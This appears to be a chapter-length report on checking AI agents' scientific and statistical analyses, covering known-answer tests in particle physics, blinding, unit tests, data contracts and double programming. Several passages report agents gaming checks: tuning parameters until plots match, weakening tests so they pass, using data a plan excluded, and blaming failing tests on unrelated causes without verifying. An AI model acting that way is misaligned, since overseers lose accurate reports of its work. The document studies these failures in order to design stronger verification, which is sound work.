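Particle physicists have applied the same checks to agents. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 short instructions and archived data from two detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The agents planned and ran six analyses, and the researchers compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values.

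Eight of the agent's nine values agreed with the published ones to within two standard deviations of the combined uncertainty. The exception was the width of the Z boson, which determines how quickly the particle decays. The agent found 2.451 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), against a published 2.495, a gap of 3.4 standard deviations. In its write-up, the agent attributed the gap to its event selection, which kept different shares of collisions at different beam energies. The agent had corrected for this imperfectly, and because the width depends on comparing rates between energies, the fitted width came out too small. If this had been a new measurement, there would have been no published width to compare it with.

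Some of the eight agreements are only weak evidence of accuracy. The agent measured the strength of the strong nuclear force as 0.106 with an uncertainty of 0.020, and the accepted value is 0.118. Its estimate was about 10% low but still counted as agreement because the uncertainty was larger than the difference. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading such results as precise.

The agent wrote its own test of how well a statistical model fitted the data, but the test was faulty and made every fit look nearly perfect, with p-values around 0.99. When the agent replaced it with a standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.065. A positive control, in which the test is run on a deliberately wrong model, would have exposed the fault quickly, because a working test should reject that model.

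*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more systematically than these single analyses did. It gave them simulated data from CMS, one of CERN's large detectors, and tasks such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. An agent had up to seven and a half hours to develop a pipeline on one dataset. The evaluators then froze the pipeline and ran it on as many as 40 other datasets, which they call sealed worlds. They had set a different true mass in each and altered how the simulated detector responded. Some worlds could contain no Higgs signal, which makes them negative controls.

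For each world, the score uses the pull, z, which is the reported value minus the true value, divided by the reported uncertainty σ. The penalty relative to an expert's analysis with uncertainty σ_ref is

ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1).

The first term rewards precision, and the second penalizes results that lie further from the truth than their uncertainties allow. An agent that reports half the uncertainty it should lowers the first term by about 0.69, but its average z² rises from 1 to 4, which raises the second term by 1.5 and makes the total score worse. Ignoring the data and reporting a very wide uncertainty can pass simulation-based calibration, but it worsens this score because it raises the first term.

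Novák and colleagues tested eleven models in 99 sessions per task. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60% of the expert score over four tasks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31%. The agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. A reader could not have detected this from a single result, because a narrow margin of error looks like a sign of good work.

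Results also varied widely between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5's best session reached 89% of the expert score, while its average was 49%. Passing a known-answer check therefore applies only to the pipeline that was tested, and any new script the agent writes has to be checked separately.

Novák and colleagues also tested their scoring method by submitting pipelines with deliberate flaws. On the Higgs mass task, a pipeline that reported a remembered value scored below 1%, one that skipped a necessary detector calibration scored 4%, and one that understated its uncertainties scored 34%. A pipeline that ignored part of the data still scored 76%, higher than any model's average. The total score is therefore a poor guide to whether an analysis contains a serious flaw, and its separate terms are more useful for finding one.

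### How the check fails

The agent may have learned the answer in training. The model in the Moorfields experiment could recall the published number of eyes without seeing the data, and the mass of the Higgs boson, 125 GeV, will appear many times in most models' training data. In a small simulation, Novák and colleagues scored an imaginary analysis that always reports 125. It beat the expert on a single dataset where the true mass was 125. Over sets of ten datasets with different masses, this analysis and six other kinds of flawed analysis each scored below the expert at least 96% of the time.

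People and agents can also adjust a pipeline until its output matches the known answer. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a theoretical calculation. When he looked closely, he found that it had been "adjusting parameters to make plots match rather than finding actual errors".

An agent can reach a chosen result without breaking any rule of method. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both had to make defensible choices, and both reached the assigned conclusion. The first reported 0.045 fewer points on a depression scale for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95% interval 0.023 to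 0.068 fewer). The second reported a change of almost zero. The estimates conflict less than the stated conclusions do, because the second agent's interval, converted to the same units, runs from 0.050 fewer points to 0.060 more and so includes the first agent's estimate. Still, an agent that can reach a requested conclusion can also reach a published value that it is trying to match.

A correction is harder to judge when it is justified in itself but was prompted by the answer. One of the agents in Moreno and colleagues' study measured the rate at which Higgs bosons decay to pairs of tau particles, divided by the predicted rate, so the expected answer was 1. Its first result on the real data was 0.34 ± 1.20. It then replaced an arbitrary assumption about a background process with a measurement it had already made but not used, and the result moved to 1.20 ± 1.13. The new method is better,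 but there was no statistical reason to suspect an error, because 0.34 was only about half a standard deviation from 1. If the first result had been 1.1, the agent might well have kept the arbitrary assumption.

Two errors can cancel. A script that doubles every effect and then subtracts half an hour gives the right answer when the true effect is half an hour, but when the true effect is zero, it reports that the drug reduces patients' sleep by half an hour. Varying the true value exposes most such pairs, and so does checking several outputs instead of one summary. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, a blog post about OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, describes an agent's rewrite of a statistics package called bayesm. When researchers ran the rewrite on inputs with known parameters, 11 of its 14 estimates missed the permitted tolerance, although an overall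 correlation of 0.991 suggested that it was nearly perfect.

Finally, the control may be easier than the real case, like a simulated trial in which everyone wears the wristband. The blog post gives a biology example in which an AI rewrote tools that check the quality of gene-sequencing data. In one yeast dataset, about 86% of the material should have come from exons, the parts of genes that remain in finished RNA, but the rewrite assigned about 86% to the stretches between genes. The post attributes this to the reference implementation's blind spots for some kinds of data. Physicists have the same problem when they have only one simulation. All of Novák and colleagues' sealed worlds come from simulations of one experiment, so testing a pipeline on them would not reveal that it relies on a mistake in the shared physics.

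### Blinding, hidden controls and frozen code

Physicists usually respond to this problem with blinding, which means settling the method before seeing the result. Moreno and colleagues built this into their system. The agent first develops its fit on simulated stand-ins for the data that matter, and must show, among other things, that the fit recovers injected signals. It then runs the analysis on a random 10% of the real data and stops. A physicist reads a summary and approves the full run, asks for changes or halts the project. This keeps an unwelcome result from influencing the method, as long as nobody changes the method afterwards. When someone does, as with the Higgs decay, readers need to see the results before and after the change, and Moreno and colleagues report both.

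Blinding an agent to a published value is harder, because the agent may have read the value in training or may look it up. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, a 2026 case study, researchers had an agent rebuild a published collider analysis and told it not to use the published numbers as tuning targets. This offers some protection, but only if the agent obeys, and at Moorfields every completed run under the investigators' plan used a variable that the plan excluded. It is safer to test the agent on data simulated with a different true value, such as a Higgs boson mass of 115 GeV, so that an agent that repeats the published 125 GeV gets the wrong answer.

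Controls also work better if the agent doesn't know which cases they are, or if someone chooses them after the code is frozen. The clinic could ask a colleague who hasn't worked on the script to simulate trials with a secret effect, sometimes zero, and include data from a few wristbands left on bedside tables. If the agent revises the script after seeing how it scored, the colleague needs to generate new trials, because the old ones are no longer hidden.

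The computer does most of the repetition, so experts spend their time mainly on designing the controls. Novák and colleagues say that people still have to decide which properties of the simulated worlds should vary, and by how much. They make those decisions once per task and can then test any number of agents. A laboratory that runs the same kind of analysis every week can reuse its controls in the same way. For a single trial like the sleep clinic's, all the design work goes into checking one result, and the most valuable part may be the hour that someone who knows the patients spends listing what could go wrong with a wristband.

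## Human-written tests and data contracts

A known-answer check on the whole pipeline can reveal an error without showing which step caused it, so people test the pieces separately. A unit test runs one piece of code, such as the function that joins two tables, on a small input and compares the output with a result someone worked out beforehand. A data contract is a set of rules checked against the real data on every run. The clinic needs both, because a unit test can show that the code handles a duplicate record correctly but not whether today's file contains one.

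### A join and a cut-off

Suppose the sleep clinic keeps patients' details in one table and wristband recordings in another. It plans to include patients who score 15 or more on an insomnia questionnaire, use one night per patient, report sleep in hours, and treat a recording of 0 as missing. An agent has written a function that joins the tables by patient number and applies these rules. To test it, the clinic's statistician makes up six patients and works out the correct output by hand.

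| Patient | Group | Insomnia score | Recorded minutes | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Drug | 18 | 420 | 7.0 hours |
| P2 | Drug | 22 | 450, uploaded twice | 7.5 hours, in one row |
| P3 | Placebo | 15 | 390 | 6.5 hours |
| P4 | Placebo | 20 | 0 | One row, sleep missing |
| P5 | Placebo | 11 | 480 | No row |
| P6 | Placebo | 19 | 360 | 6.0 hours |

The function could easily give P2 two rows in the join, one for each upload, or keep only scores above 15 in the filter instead of 15 or more. A filter error of this kind excluded 184 eyes at Moorfields.

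| Version of the function | Rows after the join | Rows after the cut-off | Drug minus placebo, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Duplicated join | 7 | 6 | 1.08 |
| Wrong inequality | 6 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Both errors | 7 | 5 | 1.33 |

All four differences look plausible. A test that the join leaves six rows catches the duplicate but misses the wrong inequality. A test that P3 appears in the output catches the inequality error. If the function contains both errors, the final table still has the correct number of rows, five, so a test of the final count alone passes. The statistician should therefore check both the count and the list of patient numbers after each step. P3 also has to score exactly 15, because with a score of 16, P3 would be kept under either inequality, and no test on these six patients could distinguish the two.

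In a property-based test, the statistician states a rule that the output must obey, and software generates hundreds of random tables to find one that breaks it. Here the rule could be that every patient with a score of 15 or more appears exactly once and nobody else appears. The random tables can include combinations the statistician did not think of, such as a patient with two uploads, one of which is a zero. However, they can miss values exactly at the cut-off. If the questionnaire runs from 0 to 28 and all scores are equally likely, a table of 100 patients will include a 15 about 97% of the time. If the cut-off were on a blood measurement with several decimals, a random value would almost never land on it, so testers add such cases by hand.

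Metamorphic tests make a known change to the input and check for a known change in the output. Shuffling the patients or changing the units did not reveal that the clinic's original script averages in the zeros, but adding 30 minutes to every night that a drug patient recorded does. The difference between the groups should grow by 30 minutes, but the faulty script's difference grows by only 27, because ten of the 100 drug patients in that trial recorded nothing. Adding 30 minutes to every row in the drug group, zeros included, would miss the fault because the difference would grow by the expected 30 minutes.

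The expected change also has to be certain, or the test raises false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on language models, such as checking that a paraphrased question gets the same answer. The researchers examined 937 apparent violations by hand and found that about 62% were real. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, and two different answers may both be acceptable. Arithmetic on a table has neither problem, so metamorphic tests suit the numerical steps of an analysis better than steps such as having an agent sort doctors' free-text notes.

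### How a contract stops a run

The clinic's data contract might contain these rules:

- Before the join, each patient number appears once in each table, and every recording belongs to a known patient.
- After the join, the table has as many rows as there are patients.
- Before averaging, every value for sleep is between 1 and 16 hours or marked as missing.
- The share of missing values differs by no more than five percentage points between the groups.

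The pipeline runs a checking program between steps and starts the next step only if every rule holds. If a rule fails, the program reports the rule and the rows that broke it, then exits with an error, so the table never reaches the statistical model. P2's second upload would stop the run before the join. If a script didn't convert minutes to hours, the range rule would stop the run, because 420 is not between 1 and 16. The last rule would have stopped the analysis of the clinic's original trial, where 10% of the drug group and 2% of the placebo group had no recording. The rule doesn't show why the patients took the wristband off, but it lets a person look into it before the script drops them.

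A contract exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. An agent will usually try to repair them, and its repairs need checking too. An agent might respond to P2's duplicate by keeping the first row, which is right if the wristband uploaded one night twice and wrong if it uploaded two different nights. It might also loosen the rule, which the clinic can prevent by storing the contract where the agent can read but not edit it, and by having a person approve each change.

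Data contracts are poor at detecting missing rows. The rule "every score in the final table is at least 15" still holds after a wrong inequality has removed P3. To detect the loss, the contract needs an expected list or count of rows from a source other than the script.

### Where the expected values come from

If the agent misreads "15 or more" as "more than 15", it may write a filter that leaves out P3 and then a test whose expected output also leaves out P3. The test passes because both contain the same misreading. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would cite to defend such a test's verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write the standard of correctness or serve as it. In 35, the verdict rests mainly on a written description of what the software should do. In 17 it rests on the existing code or its tests, in another 17 on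 what the model learned in training, and in only seven on criteria that a person supplied. A test whose expected values come from the code will catch later changes, but not a bug already in that code.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that language models wrote in the same session as their own faulty code with tests they wrote in a new session from the task description alone. The study used programming exercises that the models had solved incorrectly, and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. The models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same session and 25% when they wrote them in a new one. Asking them to reason step by step did not close the gap. When a model had the code, giving it the task description as well made no statistically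 significant difference, which suggests that it based the expected results in its tests on the code.

Both rates are low partly by design, because the researchers discarded code that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the subtlest fault for each exercise. Most of the five models were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better. The comparison still supports the easy precaution of having the tests written from the plan, in a new session, before any code exists. A new session won't prevent a misreading that the model would make every time, so a person should work out the expected result, or take it from an outside source, for the few values on which the conclusion depends.

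### What agents' own tests are worth

Coding agents write better tests than people do, by the usual measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to replace them. They planted small bugs in the working code, such as an altered comparison, and measured the share that made at least one test fail. The human tests caught 63% of the bugs on average, compared with 82% for Claude Code's tests, 78% for Cursor's and 72% for Codex's. The agents' lead was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex only matched the human tests.

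In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that code that passed an agent's own tests was only slightly more likely than average to pass tests the agent had never seen. They had ten agents build and extend software features over several stages, and checked each stage with hidden tests. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 74% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

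These results are compatible because the two experiments differed in what the agent had to work out. Pasternak and colleagues started from working code, so an agent could read the correct expected values off it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to work out the correct behaviour itself, so its tests could repeat its mistakes. Even when the agent's tests exercised every requirement, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests. The hidden tests were not arbitrary. In a sample of 60 such failures that did not follow from an earlier failed stage, the specifications stated the missed expectation outright in 34 cases, and it followed from the specifications or the existing code in the other 26. An AI-performed analysis of new data is closer to this second situation, although both experiments used ordinary software rather than scientific analyses.

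Agents also sometimes make tests pass without meeting the requirements the tests were meant to check. In 11% of 675 Codex runs that Pasternak and colleagues examined, the agent kept tests that preserved faulty behaviour or had been weakened by the agent until they no longer established the intended property. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to explain away failures. In 321 of 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed something unrelated or already broken. It had verified this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those stages. A reviewer who sees that all tests pass should therefore check what the agent changed in the test files. Keeping some tests where the agent can neither see nor edit them is better still.

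*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares agents' tests with human-written ones and finds no large gap in how strictly they check results. But 11.6% of the agents' checks followed patterns that the researchers' classification did not recognise, compared with 1.5% of the human ones, and a reviewer needs time to work out whether such a check does anything. The statistician can find out quickly by breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing "15 or more" to "more than 15", and seeing whether any test fails.

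### PROVE and StatClaim

Drug companies submit hundreds of tables to regulators, and the same patient count may appear in many of them. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes PROVE, a system that checks such tables for consistency. A language model may help to recognise what a row means, for example that two differently worded labels refer to the same side effect, but only fixed programs check the numbers. They recalculate each percentage from its count and denominator, check that a subgroup never exceeds the group it belongs to, and compare related tables. Each finding lists the expected value, the observed value and the cell it came from.

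Lu and colleagues tested PROVE on ten simulated cancer trials. For each, they made a clean set of tables and a copy with 15 planted discrepancies. When the row labels matched the system's vocabulary, it found every discrepancy and raised no false alarms. They then reworded some labels without changing their meaning. With exact label matching, PROVE found 53% of the discrepancies on average, and with the language model's help it found 99%. Seven biostatisticians, who each reviewed one set of tables for 15 minutes to an hour, found 47%, and about half of what they flagged was not a planted discrepancy.

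The comparison favors the software because all the planted discrepancies were of types that PROVE has rules for. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't estimate its performance on naturally occurring errors. Consistent tables can also be wrong. If the clinic's script dropped P3 before making its first table, every later table could omit P3 too and still agree with the first.

*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) introduces a small programming language for checking a study's design before the data arrive. A researcher declares the parts of the design, including the group sizes, stopping rule, hypothesis and statistical test, and a compiler checks whether they fit together. For instance, if the researcher declares several measurements per patient, the compiler rejects an ordinary t-test that treats them as separate patients. If a declaration is invalid, the statistical calculations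 do not run, much as a broken data contract stops a pipeline.

A valid design may still lack support for a claim made about it. For example, a trial might have 50 patients per group and use a standard test that should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. If the group sizes are fixed, StatClaim can prove this limit using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the researcher then changes the plan so that the trial may stop at any point depending on the results, StatClaim reports that the limit now lacks a justification. Its output also states that this is not evidence of a higher error rate.

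Manathunga tested the language on 102 published designs for two-stage cancer trials, and StatClaim verified the limits on error and power (the chance of detecting a real effect) for all 102. He also encoded part of the analysis plan for a trial in chronic lung disease, and the calculated power agreed with all four of the plan's statements about power. The plan and the protocol did not state whether a higher number was better for one symptom score, so StatClaim's report lists the direction as an assumption for someone to confirm. An agent writing ordinary code might have picked a direction without mentioning it.

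The lung-disease program leaves out the rules for which patients belong in each analysis. It covers the design but not the script that later analyses the data, so catching a wrong inequality in that script would require a different check, such as the statistician's test with P3.

### Tolerances and upkeep

Computers round decimal numbers, so a test that demands exact equality can fail on correct code. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in the reverse order gives 0.6. Testers therefore accept a result if

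|result − expected| ≤ a + r × |expected|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. If the clinic allowed a difference of 0.1 hours, its test would accept the duplicated join, which changes the answer from 1.00 to 1.08. The tolerance has to be wide enough for rounding and narrower than the smallest error worth catching. Patient numbers and row counts need no tolerance at all, which is one reason to test them.

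Changing the hardware can change the order of the arithmetic, and so the rounding, because graphics processors split a long sum among many small units and combine the parts. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code* gives the example of MHCflurry, an immunology package, where all 315 lines of a test passed on an ordinary processor but 280 missed the tolerance on a graphics processor. Such mismatches may be harmless rounding or a real fault. Running the old, trusted version on both machines helps to tell which, because it shows how much difference the hardware makes by itself. Rounding conventions also differ between software packages. One patient in eight is 12.5%, which SAS, a statistics package common in drug trials, rounds to 13 and Python rounds to 12, so a check on percentages has to specify which convention applies.

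Having more tests also means more maintenance. In Pasternak and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's tests covered 2.2 lines of code each, compared with 8.5 for the human tests, so a change to the code may require revising many more of Claude Code's tests. Translating tests into another programming language is riskier. When agents translated human-written tests from C++ to Rust, the Rust versions caught fewer planted bugs than the originals in 55% of projects.

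Existing tests may not run the code that an agent adds. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that existing tests ran only 27% of the lines that agents had changed in Python projects, and 61.5% in Java projects. PROVE's results with reworded labels show how a check can stop working even if nobody changes it, because a rule that cannot find its row finds no errors there. A check that fails when its input is missing is safer than one that skips the missing input.

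A test can keep passing after it has stopped being useful. If the clinic lowers its cut-off from 15 to 12 and the statistician updates only the code, P3, with a score of 15, is no longer on the boundary, so the test passes whether or not the script includes patients who score exactly 12. Somebody has to change P3's score to 12 for the test to check the boundary again.

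## Independent reimplementation

The statistician's six invented patients exposed a wrong inequality only because someone thought to include one who scored exactly 15. With independent reimplementation, nobody has to guess where an error might be, because two separately written versions of the analysis are compared on the real data. An error in only one version shows up as a disagreement. If both versions contain the same error, they agree, and the clinic trusts a wrong result. The check is therefore less useful the more often the two implementers make the same mistakes.

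### Double programming in drug trials

Companies that run drug trials have long checked their work this way. Truong (2017), in *Automate Validation of CDISC SDTM with SAS*, describes the first four of these steps for data that a company submits to the US Food and Drug Administration:

1. Two programmers receive the same specification, which states how to derive each variable.
2. The second programmer writes a separate program in a separate folder and uses none of the first programmer's code.
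3. A comparison program matches the two output tables patient by patient and lists every difference.
4. The second programmer works out which version caused each difference and tells the first programmer and the project manager. If it isn't obvious which version is right, the project manager decides.
5. Reviewers sign a report of what the two programmers did and found.

The sign-off step appears in *Database Validation, Programming and Standards* (2023), a guide for trial data managers on building databases. It calls for approval signatures and for independent quality staff to approve the results. For the analysis itself, Finnemeyer and Phares report in *Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* that companies should document their quality control and keep the records under the international guideline on good clinical practice.

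Suppose the sleep clinic's first program keeps only patients who score above 15 on the insomnia questionnaire, and the second keeps those who score 15 or more. The comparison lists every patient who appears in only one of the two tables. The plan specifies "15 or more", so the first program is wrong. If the plan had specified only "a cut-off of 15", both programmers could claim to have followed it, and the statistician would have to settle the rule and rewrite that sentence of the plan before either programmer reran their program.

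Regulators treat double programming as optional. The British regulator's guide lists it as one of several acceptable methods, along with checking the output against the raw data and reviewing the code. It is still the most common choice in British academic trials. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the country's registered trials units, in which 24 of the 31 that replied used independent programming, mostly for the trial's main outcome.

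The second programmer's independence is hard to maintain. Finnemeyer and Phares, writing for a working group of the industry association PHUSE, note that second programmers usually check their work against the first programmer's results, and occasionally against the code. At worst, they adjust their own program until it gives the same numbers, copying any errors in the first programmer's results. Randall and Coar, who favour matching the amount of checking to the risk, call full independent reproduction the gold standard but add that mistakes still happen with it.

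### AI as first or second programmer

AI can now fill either role. Attri and Becker (2026), who work for the statistics company SAS Institute, describe a product in which a language model acts as the first programmer. The model converts raw trial data into the standard formats, builds the analysis datasets and produces the final tables, along with the code for each.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, gave the second programmer's role to an AI agent. Their system, developed at the drug company Merck, runs the agent in its own session and blocks its access to the first programmer's code, logs and output. Before writing any code, the agent lists the source, logic and edge cases for each variable, and flags anything the specification leaves unclear. A human programmer corrects and approves the list, and the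 agent then writes the program from it.

Yan and Zhang tried this on public data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients, comparing the agent's five datasets with validated versions. The datasets' average match rates ranged from 97.1% to 100%. The worst variable was a visit number that matched in only 90.9% of records, because the agent had assigned visits to time windows differently. The agent's output had passed all 13 logical rules that Yan and Zhang set, for example that a change from baseline equals the new value minus the baseline. The comparison therefore found differences that a data contract with those rules would have missed.

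Yan and Zhang conclude that every mismatch came from an ambiguity that the agent had flagged beforehand. Their results don't quite support this, because the paper lists no flagged ambiguities for the laboratory dataset, where 3.8% of one variable's values did not match. The experiment shows that the agent's version usually comes close to a correct one. But it included no faulty first program, so it doesn't show how many of a first programmer's errors the agent would expose.

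An agent can lose its independence without anyone intending it. For one variable, the specification required small trial sites to be grouped but gave no size cutoff, and the agent's program opened the validated dataset and inferred the rule from the answers there. An automated code review caught the problem. Yan and Zhang expect this not to happen in real use, where the agent cannot open the first programmer's files, but a laboratory that runs both agents in one shared folder has no such block.

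### How often both versions are wrong

Suppose each version is wrong with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their errors. At r = 0, knowing that one version is wrong tells you nothing about the other, and at r = 1 they are always right or wrong together. The probability that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

The first term is the share of double errors that would occur by coincidence, and the second is the extra share that comes from common causes. With p = 0.1, the possibilities are:

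| Correlation r | Both wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Two wrong versions can still disagree if they are wrong in different ways. The share of analyses with an undetected error is therefore the probability that both versions are wrong multiplied by the chance that two wrong outputs agree. If that chance is 60% and r is 0.5, the share is 3.3%, a third of all the errors in the first version.

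The chance that two wrong outputs agree tends to rise with the correlation. Two programmers who misread the same sentence will usually arrive at the same wrong number, which rarely happens when their mistakes are unrelated. If wrong outputs agree 5% of the time at r = 0 and 80% of the time at r = 0.5, the undetected share rises from 0.05% to 4.4%.

Nobody knows r, the correlation between two agents' errors, for a new analysis, but a laboratory can estimate it from tasks with known answers. Suppose two agents each fail 20 of 200 tasks (p = 0.1), and 11 of those tasks are the same. Both agents then fail on 5.5% of tasks, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Subtracting 1% from 5.5% and dividing by p × (1 − p), which is 0.09, gives r = 0.5.

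In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

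Programmers' errors can be correlated even if they have no contact with each other, because some problems are harder than others. If one analysis in five contained a trap like the clinic's zeros, and each programmer independently fell into it half the time and made no other mistakes, each would be wrong in 10% of analyses. Both would be wrong in a quarter of the analyses with a trap, or 5% of all analyses. That is five times the 1% expected by chance and corresponds to r = 0.44.

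Two language models have more in common than two programmers do, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because such questions usually offer a short list of answers, whereas a data analysis can go wrong in many more ways. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for anyone choosing a second implementer.

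### Who should write the second version

The cheapest option is to run the same model again. This catches errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the model repeats, such as the strict inequality that dropped the same 184 eyes from six Moorfields runs. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that two copies of one model will tend to make the same misreadings, and they treat only the human reviewer in their system as independent.

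A model from another company should share fewer of these habits, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve.

A second version written in another programming language uses different libraries and default settings, so comparing the results can reveal errors caused by either. If the same model writes both versions, though, it will probably repeat any misreading of the plan. Different defaults, such as rounding conventions, also cause mismatches when neither version is wrong.

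A human programmer may know things that the plan omits, and is more likely than an agent to question a record of a patient sleeping zero hours. But using human programmers doesn't guarantee independent errors, since those in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs. A person who starts from the agent's draft also loses most of the advantage.

A less accurate implementer can catch more of an agent's errors than a more accurate one if its own mistakes are less correlated with the agent's. Suppose the agent's analysis is wrong 10% of the time and, as a worst case, two wrong versions always agree. A second run of the same model, also wrong 10% of the time and with errors correlated with the first run's at r = 0.5, exposes 45% of the first run's errors. A junior programmer who is wrong 30% of the time, but independently of the agent, exposes 70% of them. The junior programmer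 also causes more false alarms. In 27% of all analyses, the junior programmer will be wrong and the agent right, compared with 4.5% for the second run, and someone has to investigate each of these disagreements.

### What disagreements turn out to be

In *Code availability is not enough*, Zhang and Peng (2026) traced the causes of disagreements between published analyses and their reimplementations. They used a project in which 29 research teams had analysed the same football data to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Claude Opus 4.5 read a shortened version of each team's report and extracted a schema, a structured list of the team's decisions and the reasons for them. It then wrote new code from the schema alone. Zhang and Peng left out four teams whose methods took too long to compute. The new code's estimate was close to the published one for 19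 of the other 25 teams and clearly different for six.

The new code caused two of the six gaps. These were silent errors in the check itself, because the code rearranged the data incorrectly but still ran to the end. Three gaps came from the teams' reports. One report named the referee's country as a variable when the team had used the player's country. Another didn't make clear whether two variables entered the model by themselves or in combination with others. The third didn't state how the software had coded the football leagues, which the statistics packages SPSS and R do differently by default. Zhang and Peng could not explain the sixth gap.

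None of the five explained gaps came from a mistake in a team's original calculation. This was partly due to the study's design, because the teams were skilled and the new code was based only on their written descriptions. But it means that a disagreement should prompt an investigation of both versions and the plan. A clinic that always assumed the first version was wrong would sometimes replace a correct result with an incorrect one.

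Disagreements are much more common when the second implementer has to choose the method. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, main claim and text of 180 published studies and had it test each claim five times with its own code. They measured results by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation between individuals. The sleep clinic's half-hour benefit, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, is a d of 0.42.

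The model produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. In 24% of these studies, its average over the five runs fell within 0.05 of the published d, which is equivalent to 3.6 minutes of sleep in the clinic's trial. It reached the same conclusion as the published study in 80%. Some mismatches were likely because the original data were unavailable for part of the sample, and the model used data from a later replication instead. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, mostly with original data, the model came within 0.05 of the published d in 40% and the human analysts in 28%. Holtdirk and colleagues don't take this to mean that the model was more accurate, because the human analysts could use any defensible method.

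At these rates, the clinic can learn very little from a difference in the estimate, because estimates normally differ. Agreement on the conclusion is also weak evidence, because many defects would change the size of the effect without changing the conclusion that the drug lengthens sleep.

Holtdirk and colleagues also removed the methods section from each paper, and the share of close matches stayed at 24%. When the model had only the abstract, the share was 22%. They suggest that the model chose its analysis mainly from the claim and the layout of the data. If so, the model was poorly suited to checking whether someone had followed a written method, because the written method had little influence on its analysis. In double programming, the person in charge should confirm that the second implementer followed the plan before interpreting a match.

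Some systems remove the disagreement automatically. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code from a published paper, runs it, and has a language model score the output against the paper's tables from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the system lists the differences and revises the code until the score reaches 95 or it runs out of attempts. This is useful for finding out what a paper left unstated. But the final match is weak evidence for the original result because the code was revised to produce it, as when a human programmer reverse-engineers the answer. Only the first attempt, made before any feedback, is independent, so a laboratory using such a system should save it.

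### A fault in the shared plan

Two programmers who follow the clinic's plan correctly will both drop the patients who have no recording. Their tables will match in every cell, but the result may still overstate the drug's benefit. Finnemeyer and Phares list this as a basic weakness of double programming, since both programmers work from the same plan, specification and source data, and any misunderstanding that starts there can reach both programs. In the formula, this problem appears as a correlation close to 1, whoever writes the second version.

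*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRepr, a framework in which one language model reimplements another's analysis. The first model, the analyst, produces a written workflow, code and a conclusion. The second, the inspector, receives the workflow with little else and writes new code from it. The analysis counts as reproducible if both programs give the same result. Zeng and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,032 tasks with known answers, using GPT-4o as the inspector.

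Reproducible analyses were correct significantly more often than the others, so agreement was some evidence of correctness. But on the 239 hardest tasks, which came from real scientific work, the best-performing setup produced reproducible analyses in 171, and no setup answered more than 85 correctly. In at least 86 of the 171, just over half, the inspector had therefore faithfully rebuilt a faulty workflow and matched a wrong answer. The true number of wrong answers may be a little lower, because each task had only one accepted answer, and two experienced human analysts matched it on only two-thirds of the tasks.

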